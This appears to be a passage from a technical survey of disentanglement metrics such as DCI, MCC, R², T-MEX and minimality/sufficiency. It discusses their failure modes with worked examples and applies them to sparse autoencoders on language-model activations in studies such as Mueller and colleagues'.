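Yao and colleagues propose T-MEX, a measure for concepts that influence one another. The researcher first makes a table of zeros and ones showing which concepts each feature should depend on. For each feature and concept, the researcher then tests statistically whether the feature still depends on the concept once the values of all the other concepts are known. The results form a second such table, and the T-MEX score is the number of entries in which the two tables differ. Lower scores are better, and both missing and unwanted dependencies raise the score.

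They tested T-MEX on simulated data with three hidden concepts and a representation that should contain only the first. Model A was well trained and model B undertrained. For model C, they took the output of model A and mixed in the other two concepts. The table shows averages over 50 data sets of 4,096 examples each.

| Model | T-MEX | R², concept 1 | R², concept 2 | R², concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
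| A | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| C | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Model A's representation predicts concepts 2 and 3 fairly well only because concept 1 is related to them. Model C predicts them less well, even though its representation has those concepts mixed in. Comparing R² values would therefore identify the wrong representation as contaminated. T-MEX detects both unwanted dependencies in model C every time. Two entries should be 0 and each is tested at the 5% level, so chance alone would give an average score of up to 0.1. Model A's score of 0.12 is therefore about what a clean representation should get.

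In another experiment, they trained 2,400 models to recognise grooming in videos of ants and used the predictions to estimate the effect of a treatment. Among models with over 80% accuracy, those with a T-MEX of 0 gave less biased estimates than those with a T-MEX of 1. This is useful evidence because few measures of disentanglement have been checked against a practical outcome.

T-MEX also avoids the mistake described in the second section, where a pure tense feature is scored as entangled because a linear probe uses it to cancel tense in another feature. T-MEX holds the other concepts fixed instead of combining features, and the pure feature doesn't vary with sentiment once tense is known, so it would pass.

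T-MEX would be difficult to apply to a sparse autoencoder because nobody can say in advance which of 16,384 features should represent tense. Four concepts would also require 65,536 tests. If no dependencies existed, about 3,300 of these would still be positive by chance at the 5% level. Yao and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests, but the correction makes weak dependencies harder to detect. Each test gives only a yes or no, so with enough data, a tense feature with a trace of sentiment counts the same as an even mixture of the two.

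### Scoring groups of features

C penalises any concept that takes up several features, including concepts that need several. One remedy is to score groups of features. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) does this for image models that divide their features into slots, each intended to describe one object. It adds up the importances of all features in a slot for all properties of an object, which gives a smaller table of slots against objects. The usual entropies of this table measure whether each slot describes one object. Adding up across slots instead gives a table that shows whether a property such as colour has its own place within every slot.

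Ordinary D and C are the special case in which every feature is its own group. Dang-Nhu also proves that if the object table and the property table both have a D of at least 1 − ε, the ungrouped D is at least 1 − 2ε. For example, if both tables score 0.95, the ungrouped D is at least 0.90. The same bound holds for C.

Slots make scoring harder because a model may put the same object in slot 1 for one image and in slot 3 for the next. Dang-Nhu's method alternates between fitting the probe and reordering each image's slots to match the probe. On images of simple shapes, object-level disentanglement reached about 90%. The method's ranking of models differed from that of a standard pixel-level measure of object separation. Removing the training penalty that encourages disentanglement lowered the object-level score but tended to improve the pixel-level measure.

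Grouping could help with feature splitting in language models. In the invented matrix from the second section, features 4 and 5 hold 50% and 40% of the importance for domain, and C for domain is 0.41. Treating the two features as one group raises C to 0.77. But the groups have to come from something other than the importance matrix, such as the similarity of the features' decoder directions. Otherwise, a researcher could hide almost any splitting from the score by merging features after seeing which concept they predicted.

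### Entropy without concept labels

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, use entropy without concept labels. They calculate how much each pixel of an image contributes to each feature, turn each pixel's contributions into shares, and take the entropy of those shares across features. They then average over pixels and images. A low value means that each pixel affects few features.

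They trained 120 image models on handwritten digits and another 120 on simple shapes, with three strengths of the penalty that encourages disentanglement. The entropy fell as the penalty rose, with rank correlations of −0.56 for digits and −0.76 for shapes. But the entropy stayed fairly close to its maximum, so most pixels still affected several features.

Label-free entropy can't replace D when labels are missing, because it can be high even when the features are perfectly disentangled. The position and size of a shape are separate concepts, but both depend on the pixels at its edges, so a pure feature for each can rely on exactly the same pixels. Similarly, in the sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrated", the last word carries information about both tense and sentiment, so a pure feature for each would have to rely on it.

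### Studies of agreement between measures

In the first large comparison, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models with six methods on seven data sets and ranked them by six measures. The measures were D, MIG, modularity, a linear relative of MIG, and two scores that hold one concept fixed and check which features stay still. The rankings from all the measures except modularity agreed fairly strongly on three variants of a simple data set of shapes, and mildly on the other four data sets. The rankings from D and MIG were among the most similar, although D is designed to detect entanglement and MIG is designed to detect splitting.

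D and MIG probably agree more because of the models tested than because the measures are similar. Each model had ten features and only a few concepts to represent, and mixtures like the third representation in the example above lower both scores. The two scores would differ on sets of near-duplicate features.

Measures that ranked models similarly still weren't interchangeable for choosing a model. Locatello and colleagues picked the training setting with the best score and compared a new model trained that way with a randomly chosen one. The new model did at least as well in 81% of trials when they compared the two using the same measure and data set they had used to pick the setting, and in 63% when they switched to a different measure.

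Sepliarskaia and colleagues analyzed theoretically whether each measure gives high scores to all representations with the property it targets and low scores to all others. By their account, D failed both tests and MIG passed both. D failed the second test on a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.09), where it is 0.957 although the features contain little about the second concept. This objection seems weaker than the one about long tails, because informativeness would reveal the missing concept. MIG's success is also limited, because MIG targets only whether a concept is split across features, so a single feature that holds every concept counts as a success.

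Carbonneau and colleagues repeated the ranking exercise with 36 settings of one model on two data sets and found that many pairs of measures agreed weakly or even ranked models in opposite orders. To find out why, they built representations by hand. When they added noise to a perfect representation, MIG fell steadily while D stayed high for much longer. MIG falls because noise reduces the information in each feature, whereas D depends only on how importance is divided. When they mixed each feature evenly with a neighbouring concept, MIG fell to 0, as it would for a complete mixture of all eight concepts. D stayed above 0, so it can distinguish partial from complete entanglement.

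Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) are more critical of D in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*. In two of their eight hand-built cases, D was 0.57 although they had designed the representation to be entangled. They attribute this to the influence of completeness and prefer their own measure, which gave 0.43. But these scores fit a representation with three concepts, two of which share one feature while the third has its own. One of the two features would then represent only one concept, and the formula for D gives 0.58. Their measure is lower mainly because it divides by the number of concepts instead of weighting the features.

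They also compared 45 trained models on Shapes3D, where D agreed with few of the other measures. They suggest that D's probe may have needed more tuning, in which case the disagreement would be another effect of the probe. Locatello and colleagues, by contrast, had used boosted trees and found that D and MIG agreed closely.

More recent comparisons focus on the measures used in identifiability research. Yao and colleagues examined R² and MCC in 2025, and Joshi and colleagues stress-tested both alongside D in 2026.

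### When entropy is the better choice

The strongest reason to use D for sparse autoencoders is that its weighted average gives little weight to features unrelated to the labels. When Carbonneau and colleagues supplied labels for only some of the eight concepts in a perfect representation, D stayed at its maximum, but modularity fell because it weights every feature equally. D also allows any number of features, uses every entry in a row, and has a companion score for splitting.

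The entropy score's main disadvantage is that it depends on the probe. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* criticises this dependence because the problem gets worse as the number of features grows. MIG, InfoM and InfoC avoid it by comparing one feature with one concept at a time, but they depend on how mutual information is estimated. Carbonneau and colleagues found that MIG with equal-width bins penalised perfect representations when the relation between features and concepts was strongly nonlinear.

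Comparing features one at a time can also miss information that only a combination reveals. Suppose one feature is the product of tense and sentiment, each coded as −1 or 1, and another feature is sentiment. Multiplying the two features recovers tense exactly, but the product on its own has zero mutual information with either tense or sentiment. In a table of mutual information, the product would look like a dead feature and tense would seem to be missing. A forest trained on both features can predict tense perfectly and would give importance to both features.

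D's need for labels is a drawback, but it isn't a reason to prefer these alternatives. MIG, modularity, MCC, R² and InfoMEC need the same labels, and T-MEX needs more because its tests have to hold every other relevant concept fixed. If two concepts are correlated and only one has labels, T-MEX's tests can show a dependence on the labelled concept that is due to the unlabelled one.

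## When do the scores mislead on representations whose answer is known?

When two measures give conflicting scores for a trained model, it is hard to say which is right, because nobody knows how entangled the model's features are. Joshi and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing the representations themselves. They draw the concepts from a chosen distribution and compute the features with a formula. The features might be one rescaled copy of each concept, for example, or a random mixture of all of them. Only the probes are trained, so any wrong score must come from the measure or its probe.

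Most of the tests use 1,000 examples and five concepts, and average the results over five random seeds. The probes are trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest. A false positive is a high score for a representation that doesn't recover the concepts, and a false negative is a low score for one that does. Some of these errors shrink with more examples, but others would persist even with unlimited data because the measure relies on a false assumption about the concepts or the features.

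The tests check for four properties. A good measure should:

1. give a representation the same score however correlated the concepts are;
2. give a perfect score if the features cover everything that varies independently, and a lower score if they miss any of it;
3. give the same score to equally good representations of different sizes;
4. give random features a score of about 0.

None of the measures has all four. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on identifiability from 2020 to 2025 and chose to concentrate on D, MCC and R². Of these papers, 25 relied mainly on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. Errors in MCC therefore affect far more published claims about identifiability than errors in D.

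| Representation | Concepts separated? | D | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixture of strongly correlated concepts | No | Near 0 | Up to 0.97 | 1 |
| One copy per concept, where one concept is the cube of another | Yes | Below 1 with boosted trees | 1 | 1 |
| Sine and cosine of each concept | Yes | Near 1 | 0.85 | Near 1 |
| Random mixture with ten features per concept | No | 0.80 | Too high | 1 |
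| Random features, half as many as examples | No | Somewhat above 0 | 0.83 | Near 0 |

R² is 1 for both mixtures because it measures only whether the concepts are recoverable. The tests use continuous concepts and at most 200 features, so applying their results to sparse autoencoders and to labels such as tense takes some extrapolation.

### Correlated concepts

MCC gives the clearest false positives when concepts are correlated. Joshi and colleagues derive a formula for two concepts a and b with correlation ρ and the features a + εb and εa + b, where ε is between 0 and 1. The correlation between each concept and its feature is

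(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

MCC approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1, even though the features are equally mixed at every ρ. It is lowest at ρ = −ε, so a mild negative correlation can lower MCC while a strong one raises it.

D stays near 0 for these mixtures. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, because the features score about as low as useless ones even though they preserve all the information. But a low score is correct if the goal is for each feature to stand for one concept.

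They also describe D as oversensitive to the degree of mixing, but their tests do not vary the mixing gradually. They control the mixing with the condition number κ of the matrix that turns concepts into features, and describe κ = 1 as no mixing. By their formula, κ = 1 gives a random rotation, which already mixes every concept into every feature. The condition number measures how unevenly the matrix stretches space, not how much it mixes concepts. With ten independent concepts and absolute linear weights as importances, D averages only about 0.1 for a random rotation, so scores near 0 are expected.

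Correlation between concepts can cause a more serious false negative when features are pure but noisy. Suppose each of two features is a different concept plus independent noise, and the noise has a quarter of the concept's variance. If the concepts are independent, a linear probe uses only the matching feature, and D is 1. If their correlation is 0.8, the other feature helps the probe average out the noise and gets about 25% of the importance. D falls to 0.19, although each feature still depends on only one concept.

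Such effects are hard to see in trained models. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a DCI score of 0.84 for a model trained on Shapes3D with independent concepts, and about 0.80 when one, two or three pairs of concepts are correlated. The drop is smaller than the spread of 0.10 across the three training runs with independent concepts. The model was also retrained for each data set, so any real change could come from the model or from the score.

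In their checklist for practitioners, Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated concepts. R² avoids the false positives of MCC, but only because it tests a weaker property. Researchers still need another measure to tell whether individual features are pure.

### Concepts that are functions of other concepts

Sometimes one label completely determines another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely.

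In the simplest test, one concept is the cube of another, and every concept has its own feature. The disentanglement score D should be 1, but it is lower when computed with boosted trees. A tree splits on whether a feature exceeds a threshold, and any threshold on a number corresponds to a threshold on its cube. The trees can therefore use either of the two features to predict either concept, so both features get importance for both concepts.

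If the trees divide this importance evenly, each of the two features scores as an even mixture of two concepts. D is then 0.83 with five concepts, 0.94 with ten and 0.98 with twenty. This matches what Joshi and colleagues observe: the dip shrinks as they add concepts but doesn't disappear. Collecting more examples doesn't remove the dip either.

A lasso gives the same representation a D of 1, because each concept has one feature that matches it exactly, and moving any weight to the other feature would increase the error without reducing the penalty enough to compensate. Joshi and colleagues instead explain the result by saying that a normally distributed number and its cube are uncorrelated, but the two have a correlation of about 0.77.

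It is debatable whether the boosted trees make a mistake here. A number and its cube determine each other, so no data set can show which one a feature represents. The more practical lesson is to remove redundant labels before computing D, for example when a data set labels both a text's length and the logarithm of that length.

Relations among three concepts cause a different error. If the features include current and resistance but not voltage, no information is missing, but in the tests D and R² fall as they would for a real loss. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to probes that fail to learn the relation. Even a perfect probe would not fully restore D, because it would divide the importance for voltage between the features for current and resistance and make both look less pure. With ten concepts and column normalisation, D would be 0.92 if that importance were divided evenly.

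### Dropped concepts

Joshi and colleagues also test representations that copy some concepts exactly and leave out the rest. MCC is 1 even if only one of ten concepts remains, because it pairs each feature with a concept and does not count the concepts left over. R² is proportional to the number of concepts kept.

The February 2026 preprint is inconsistent about D. An overview figure and a proof put D at 1 even when nine of ten concepts are missing, but the caption of a later figure describes D as declining steadily. Column normalisation probably explains the difference, because the proof uses raw importances, while normalising scales the noise in each missing concept's column up to full weight.

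Suppose there are K concepts, the representation has one feature for each of m of them, and the noise in each missing concept's column spreads evenly over these features. Each feature then has a share of m/K for its own concept and 1/K for every missing one, which gives

D = (m/K)(1 + log_K(m/K))

| Concepts kept, out of ten | D, raw importances | D, columns sum to 1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.9 |
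| 7 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The D values in the last column fit the declining curve, but their exact values depend on how the noise is spread across the features. With five concepts kept, D would be 0.70 if each missing concept's noise landed on a single feature, a different one for each concept. With one concept kept, D is exactly 0 regardless of the noise, because all the importance in every column must fall on the only feature.

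A researcher may get the declining version without choosing it. Scikit-learn rescales the importances of boosted trees to sum to 1 before returning them, whereas a lasso returns raw weights. Anyone quoting either result should check it against the version Joshi and colleagues published in August 2026.

### Large mixtures can look pure

The test most relevant to sparse autoencoders uses more features than concepts. Every feature is a different random mixture of all five concepts, so no feature is pure, however many there are. But D rises from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per concept to about 0.80 with ten.

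D can rise this much just because the probes overlap less. Recovering one concept from a mixture of five takes about five features, and a large representation offers many possible sets of five, so the probes for different concepts can rely on different features. As a rough model, suppose each of five probes chose five features at random and gave them equal importance. The expected D would be 0.25 with eight features and 0.84 with 50.

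D does better than MCC when each concept is spread over several features but no feature mixes concepts. When Joshi and colleagues represented each concept by its sine and cosine, D was close to 1, which is correct, because each feature depends on one concept. MCC was about 0.85, because no single feature matches a concept exactly. They also represented each concept by more features, each active in only one part of the concept's range. With ten features per concept, MCC fell to about 0.65, while D stayed near 1.

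For representations with more features than concepts, the checklist recommends reporting several measures and comparing the results with those for representations that have one feature per concept. According to the checklist, all three measures are reliable only when there are as many features as concepts and the concepts are independent. A sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and four concepts has 4,096 features per concept, compared with at most ten in this test.

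A more useful control for a sparse autoencoder might be a random mixture of the same size. A researcher could multiply the model's activations by a random matrix to get 16,384 features, set all but the largest on each sentence to zero, and compute D with the same probes. These features contain much of the same information, but nothing in their construction favours one concept per feature. If they score as high as the sparse autoencoder, its high score is little evidence of what training achieved.

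### High scores by chance

D can be close to 1 even if the features contain no information about the concepts. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 16,384 features, and each of four probes gives equal importance to ten of them chosen at random. Any two probes share about 0.006 features on average (10 × 10 / 16,384), so the expected total across the six pairs of probes is about 0.04. In more than 96% of cases, no two probes share a feature, so D is exactly 1.

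The table repeats the calculation for probes that use more features.

| Features each probe uses, out of 16,384 | Expected D | C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 16,384 | 0 | 0 |

The effect depends on the size of the representation as well as on the probe. Probes that each use ten features at random would give an expected D of 0.97 in a layer of 512 neurons, 0.86 in a representation with 100 features and 0 in one with ten. A comparison between neurons and a sparse autoencoder is therefore biased towards the autoencoder, which has more features, regardless of what either represents.

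Joshi and colleagues find only moderate inflation of D for random features, mostly when there are many features relative to the number of examples and few features per concept. They attribute the inflation to a lasso that selects a few features by chance, which the calculation also assumes. Their largest representations have 200 features, so the tests do not cover dictionaries with thousands of features.

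Informativeness detects the purely random case. A probe that relies on irrelevant features may fit its training sentences, but for a balanced two-valued concept such as tense, it will be right on about half of the held-out sentences. With 400 test sentences, chance accuracy falls between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so 53% accuracy gives no reason to interpret the probe's importances.

A partly random case is harder to detect. Suppose one feature represents a combination of all four concepts and has half the importance in every column. Each probe spreads the other half over irrelevant features, mostly different ones from those the other probes use. The informative feature scores 0, the irrelevant ones score close to 1, and D is about 0.5. The probes could be very accurate even though the only informative feature is completely entangled. Measuring importance on held-out sentences should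 help, because shuffling an irrelevant feature there doesn't reduce accuracy on average.

MCC can also be high by chance, because with many features some will happen to correlate with a concept. For m random features and n examples, Joshi and colleagues estimate the largest chance correlation as √(2 ln m / n). They advise against trusting MCC if m/n is above 0.1. This rule suits small representations better than large ones, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of m. They predict a value of 0.48 at a ratio of 0.5, which corresponds to ten features and 20 examples. With 16,384 features and 100,000 sentences, the ratio is 0.16, which is above their limit, but the estimated chance correlation is just 0.014. With the same number of features and 100 sentences, it is 0.44.

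The formula can also underestimate MCC. In the tests, MCC at a ratio of 0.5 was about 0.83, far above the prediction. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to approximations that break down in small samples. Measuring the chance score directly is safer than relying on the formula or the ratio.

### Null baselines and shuffled labels

A null baseline is the score of a representation that carries no information about the concepts. The checklist includes computing every measure on random or constant features, with the same numbers of features, concepts and examples as in the real evaluation. Random features are the better choice for D, because a probe can't use constant features, so every importance is 0 and D is undefined.

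In the tests, uniform and normally distributed random features gave almost the same results. Sparse autoencoder features resemble neither, because they are zero on most sentences and some activate far more often than others. A probe may be more likely to pick up a frequent feature than a rare one by chance, which would make the probes overlap more and lower the chance score.

Shuffling the labels avoids having to imitate the features. The researcher keeps the real activations, reassigns the labels to sentences at random, retrains the probes and recomputes all the scores. It is best to move each sentence's four labels together, because this preserves any correlation between concepts. For example, if sentences labeled fantasy are usually also labeled negative, that remains true after the shuffle. Shuffling each concept separately would remove the correlation and could make the probes overlap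 less than they should.

The researcher should also choose the probe settings again after each shuffle. A lasso penalty that suits real labels may be too weak for shuffled ones, and a penalty selected again on validation data may set every weight to zero. D is then undefined, which means that this probe would not produce a high score from noise. A forest always makes some splits, so it always yields a score.

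One shuffle gives one chance value, and repeating it 20 or more times shows how much that value varies. Real features can score below chance, so the chance value is not a lower bound as 50% accuracy is for a two-valued concept. With few features per probe, the chance value of D can be 0.999, while a fairly good representation with some real entanglement might score 0.9. Such a result would show only that D cannot separate real features from noise in this setting, and the researcher should use a different probe or a smaller set of features.

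Informativeness doesn't have this difficulty, because real information can only help a good probe on held-out data. A sensible order is to check that accuracy is clearly better with real labels than with shuffled ones, drop the concepts that fail this check, and only then compare D with its chance value.

### Removing the most important features

Another check tests whether the features with low importance lack the concept. In *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*, Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues remove the most important feature for a concept, retrain the probe on the remaining features, and repeat until one feature is left. If a single feature carries the concept, accuracy should drop sharply after the first removal.

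Zhang and colleagues tested an eight-feature model of artificial vowels. A program had generated the vowels from five concepts: three resonance frequencies, the pitch, and how quickly the pitch fades. Boosted trees assigned 98% to 100% of the importance for each resonance frequency to a single feature. But after they removed that feature, the trees could still predict the frequency fairly accurately from the others.

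The first set of importances was therefore misleading. The other features, including those that seemed to represent only pitch or fade, also carried information about the resonance frequencies, but the trees did not use it when a better source was available. As a result, D and C were both too high.

Zhang and colleagues respond by replacing the probe's importances with the mutual information between each feature and the concept, divided by the concept's entropy. They do not make the columns sum to 1, since several features can hold the same information. For the first resonance frequency, the top three features then have values of 0.79, 0.14 and 0.09, compared with 0.99, 0 and 0 from the trees. This matrix shows the duplication but still misses information that exists only in combinations of features.

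Removing features one at a time from a sparse autoencoder would take too long, but removing the top ten and then the top hundred would give most of the same information. If accuracy stays high after both removals, a high C reflects the probe's reliance on a few features, and the concept can also be read from others.

### What disentanglement means when concepts are dependent

Joshi and colleagues assume in their tests that correlation between concepts should not affect a score. Almudévar and Ortega (2024) disagree in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*. In their example, a feature that fully represents a fruit's shape must also contain information about its colour, because a banana-shaped fruit is probably yellow.

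They therefore define purity conditionally. A feature for shape is pure if, once the shape is known, the feature says nothing more about colour or anything else. Yao and colleagues use the same idea in T-MEX, which tests it for each feature and concept separately. Almudévar and Ortega instead propose two continuous scores based on mutual information, written here as I(feature; concept), and entropy H:

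minimality of a feature = highest I(feature; concept) / H(feature), over all concepts

sufficiency of a concept = highest I(feature; concept) / H(concept), over all features

Minimality is the fraction of a feature's information that concerns its main concept, and plays the role of D. Sufficiency is the fraction of a concept's information found in its best feature, and combines the roles of C and I. The overall scores are unweighted averages, over features for minimality and over concepts for sufficiency.

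They tested these scores on hand-built representations of four concepts with five values each. One setting controlled how dependent the concepts were, and another controlled how much each feature mixed them. When the features were exact copies of the concepts, minimality and sufficiency were 1 at every level of dependence, but D and C were below 1 even when the concepts were independent. This shortfall probably comes from the probe, because Carbonneau and colleagues found that a well-tuned forest gives exact copies a D of 1.

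The two groups interpret the results for mixed features in opposite ways. Almudévar and Ortega want the score of a partly mixed feature to rise as the concepts become more dependent. If nearly all bananas are yellow, a feature that mixes shape and colour is still almost entirely about shape. They fault D because it barely responds to dependence. Under the first property of Joshi and colleagues, this is an advantage, and they call such a rise in MCC a false positive.

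The appropriate standard depends on how the researcher will use the feature. If the researcher only wants to read off the shape of fruit from the same source, it hardly matters that the feature also responds to colour. But if green bananas become common, or someone changes the feature to alter shape alone, the mixture matters as much as it would with independent concepts. A score that stays low for mixed features is safer in those two cases.

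Minimality does have one clear advantage in that it detects unlabelled variation. When Almudévar and Ortega added random noise to otherwise pure features, minimality was the only score that fell. D is unaffected by such noise as long as the probe can still predict the concept. This matters for language models, where a tense feature may also respond to many things outside the four labels.

Minimality would be awkward to apply to sparse autoencoders, however. Suppose a feature is 0 in present-tense sentences and varies evenly over ten levels in past-tense ones. It predicts tense perfectly, but tense accounts for only 1 bit of its 2.66 bits of entropy, so its minimality is 0.38. Whether this is a fault depends on what the levels mean. The plain average over features is a larger problem, since most features in the dictionary are unrelated to any labelled concept and would pull the score towards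 0.

Almudévar and Ortega also compared the scores on 36 trained image models for each of three data sets. Sufficiency was the best predictor of how accurately a forest could predict a concept from a single feature and 1,000 examples. It remained so as they made the concepts more dependent on each other, while the other measures became much less predictive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because sufficiency itself measures how much a single feature reveals about a concept.

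A simpler solution is to remove the dependence from the data used for scoring. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) trains image models on correlated concepts and evaluates them on test sets without the correlation. In the example with noisy features, training the probes on such data would raise D from 0.19 back to 1. The paper's experiments also show why prediction error still needs to be reported. Several methods made the parts of a representation independent, as intended, but lost information about the concepts.

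A researcher working with artificial sentences can generate uncorrelated test data by changing the grammar's settings, but with ordinary text they have to discard examples. If tense and a two-valued sentiment label agree in 90% of 10,000 sentences, the two rarer combinations have about 500 sentences each. Cutting the other two combinations to the same size removes the correlation but leaves only about 2,000 sentences, and the smaller sample makes it harder to rule out chance overlaps between probes.

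## What have the scores shown about sparse autoencoders, probes and neurons?

Mueller and colleagues found that in two language models, most sparse autoencoder features respond to only one of the four concepts they tested, but many features respond to each concept. Disentanglement was high and completeness was low for every type of autoencoder they tried. How much we can conclude about sparse autoencoders from these scores depends on the dictionary sizes, the probes and the baselines.

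### The sentences and the two models

The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. The four concepts have 48 possible combinations of values, so there are about 21 test sentences per combination.

The concepts vary independently by default. To correlate two values, Mueller and colleagues add training sentences that have both. In the main experiment, they correlate the science domain with positive sentiment, at levels from 0 to 1. The test sentences have no such correlation, so an autoencoder that learned one merged feature for "science and positive" should do worse on them than one that learned two separate features.

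The models are Pythia-70M, with about 70 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion. Most of the autoencoders use activations from a middle layer, which has 512 neurons in Pythia and 2,304 in Gemma. The models' weights stay fixed.

### Four types of sparse autoencoder

The ReLU autoencoder is the standard version from the first section. It computes each feature as a weighted sum of the neurons and sets negative results to zero. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k largest features on each input (here, k is 128) and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the standard version's sparsity penalty.

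SpADE (sparsemax distance encoder) learns one point in activation space per feature, and a feature is active when the model's activations lie close to its point. Mueller and colleagues included it because it makes weaker assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. A ReLU feature works best if a flat boundary separates inputs with a concept from those without it, whereas SpADE can also handle more irregular boundaries.

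A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences. If the sentences differ only in tense, the difference should contain only tense. This kind of training can provably recover the true concepts under certain assumptions. There is no such proof for the other three types. However, Mueller and colleagues paired their sentences at random, and two random sentences differ in 2.4 of the four concepts on average, so the changes are less sparse than the name suggests.

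The table shows how sparse each autoencoder was and how much of the activation variance it reconstructed after training on uncorrelated concepts. "Public" refers to autoencoders that other researchers had already trained on large collections of ordinary text.

| Autoencoder | Features at zero, Pythia | Variance explained, Pythia | Features at zero, Gemma | Variance explained, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
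| ReLU | 58.7% | 99.6% | 49.6% | 98.7% |
| Top-K | 97.6% | 94.2% | 99.4% | 78.1% |
| SpADE | 58.8% | 99.7% | 96.9% | 90.6% |
| Sparse shift | 98.8% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| Public | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 93.6% |

The sparse shift figures describe differences between activations, so they can't be compared with the others. The ReLU autoencoders are hardly sparse, with 40% to 50% of their features active at once. A stronger penalty would have made them sparser but worsened reconstruction, the same tradeoff as in the Top-K autoencoder on Gemma.

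Mueller and colleagues don't state the size of their dictionaries, but the Top-K rows allow an estimate. If 128 active features are 2.4% of the dictionary, the dictionary has about 5,300 features. The same calculation gives about 21,000 for Gemma. Both estimates are roughly ten times the number of neurons in the layer.

The three further points of comparison were the neurons themselves, an untrained autoencoder with random weights, and a set of linear probes, one for each of the 11 concept values. The probes served as an upper limit because they learn from the labels.

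### The best single feature for each concept

The first test used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept value, Mueller and colleagues picked the feature that correlated with it most strongly in the training data, then measured the correlation again on the test sentences. They averaged these test correlations over the values of each concept, then over the four concepts.

The probes outscored the autoencoders up to a training correlation of 0.9, usually by a wide margin. This supports Mueller and colleagues' recommendation to train probes when the concepts of interest are already known. Among the autoencoders, the sparse shift and Top-K types scored highest. The public autoencoders came close to them, although they were never trained on these sentences, and the sparse shift autoencoder did not beat the public ones on Gemma.

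As the correlation between concepts increased, the MCC of probes and SpADE stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined, while the MCC of the sparse shift autoencoder stayed steady up to 1. A second experiment, which correlated the past tense with the passive voice, gave similar results. The main difference was that the public autoencoders were far better at finding the past tense than the ones trained on the artificial sentences, especially on Gemma.

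A steady MCC is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because the matching rule can match one feature to two concepts. Suppose an autoencoder had a single feature equal to the sum of the science and positive labels. A quarter of the test sentences are about science and a third are positive, so this feature would have a correlation of 0.68 with science and 0.74 with positive sentiment. Its MCC would be fairly high for both concepts, even though the feature doesn't separate them. When the training correlation is 1, the labels always occur together, and Mueller and colleagues point out that no method can separate two such concepts without extra assumptions.

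### High disentanglement and low completeness

Mueller and colleagues computed D, C, I and E, averaged over three training runs, to find out why the autoencoders fell short on MCC. They plot the scores as curves but don't give the numbers in the text. D, I and E were high for every type of autoencoder but not for the neurons, and C was low. They conclude that the autoencoders fail mainly by splitting concepts across features, and seldom by mixing several concepts in one feature.

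Low completeness, which they had predicted, explains the gap between the autoencoders and the probes on MCC. If ten features each carry part of "science", the best of them can correlate only moderately with the label, while a probe can add all ten together.

The result for the neurons is harder to explain. An autoencoder computes its features from the neurons, so they can't contain information that the neurons lack. In a separate check, linear probes on the same middle layers predicted every concept value almost perfectly. If the neurons still scored lower on informativeness, the likely cause is a difference in how the probes for that score were set up, such as how their inputs were scaled. A lower E or D for neurons would be less surprising, since both depend on how a representation arranges its information.

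Because C rises with dictionary size, a concept split evenly across ten features would score about 0.73 for Pythia and 0.77 for Gemma, which few people would call low. A C of 0.4 in the smaller dictionary would correspond to about 170 features per concept. So either the concepts are split across far more than ten features, or the trees used to compute importance spread it over many unnecessary features.

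### How many features a probe needs

Sparse probes give a more direct measure of splitting. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses at most k features. Mueller and colleagues chose these features by training an ordinary probe with a penalty on its weights and keeping the k features with the largest weights. They then trained a new probe on those features alone and measured how the correlation between its output and the label changed as they increased k.

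For the Top-K, SpADE, sparse shift and public autoencoders, probe performance began to level off at around ten features, by which point it had reached most of what a probe on the full activations could achieve. The ReLU autoencoders were still improving between 10 and 50 features, which makes sense because about half of their features are active at any time. Neurons in Gemma also needed more than ten. Neurons in Pythia did better, perhaps because ten neurons are a larger share of its 512-neuron layer than of Gemma's 2,304-neuron layer.

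Each sparse probe predicted just one value of domain, such as science or not science, and still needed about ten features. This rules out one harmless explanation of low completeness, that domain looks split across features only because it has four values.

They don't settle whether those ten features are fragments of one concept. A linear probe may use a feature only to cancel unwanted variation in another, as with the tense and sentiment features in the second section. Needing extra features would then be a sign of entanglement. Mueller and colleagues cite a theoretical result that probes need more features as a representation becomes more entangled. The argument that the concept has been split therefore also depends on the high D, and could be tested by checking whether each of the ten features varies with the other three concepts.

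### Autoencoders trained with concept labels

Another way to deal with splitting is to prevent it during training. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on GPT-2's activations, then continues training it with labels. The second stage reserves one unit, called a slot, for each concept. One added loss trains the correct slot to be the most active, another discourages correlation between the slots and the remaining features, and a third trains the slots to help predict the answer to a question.

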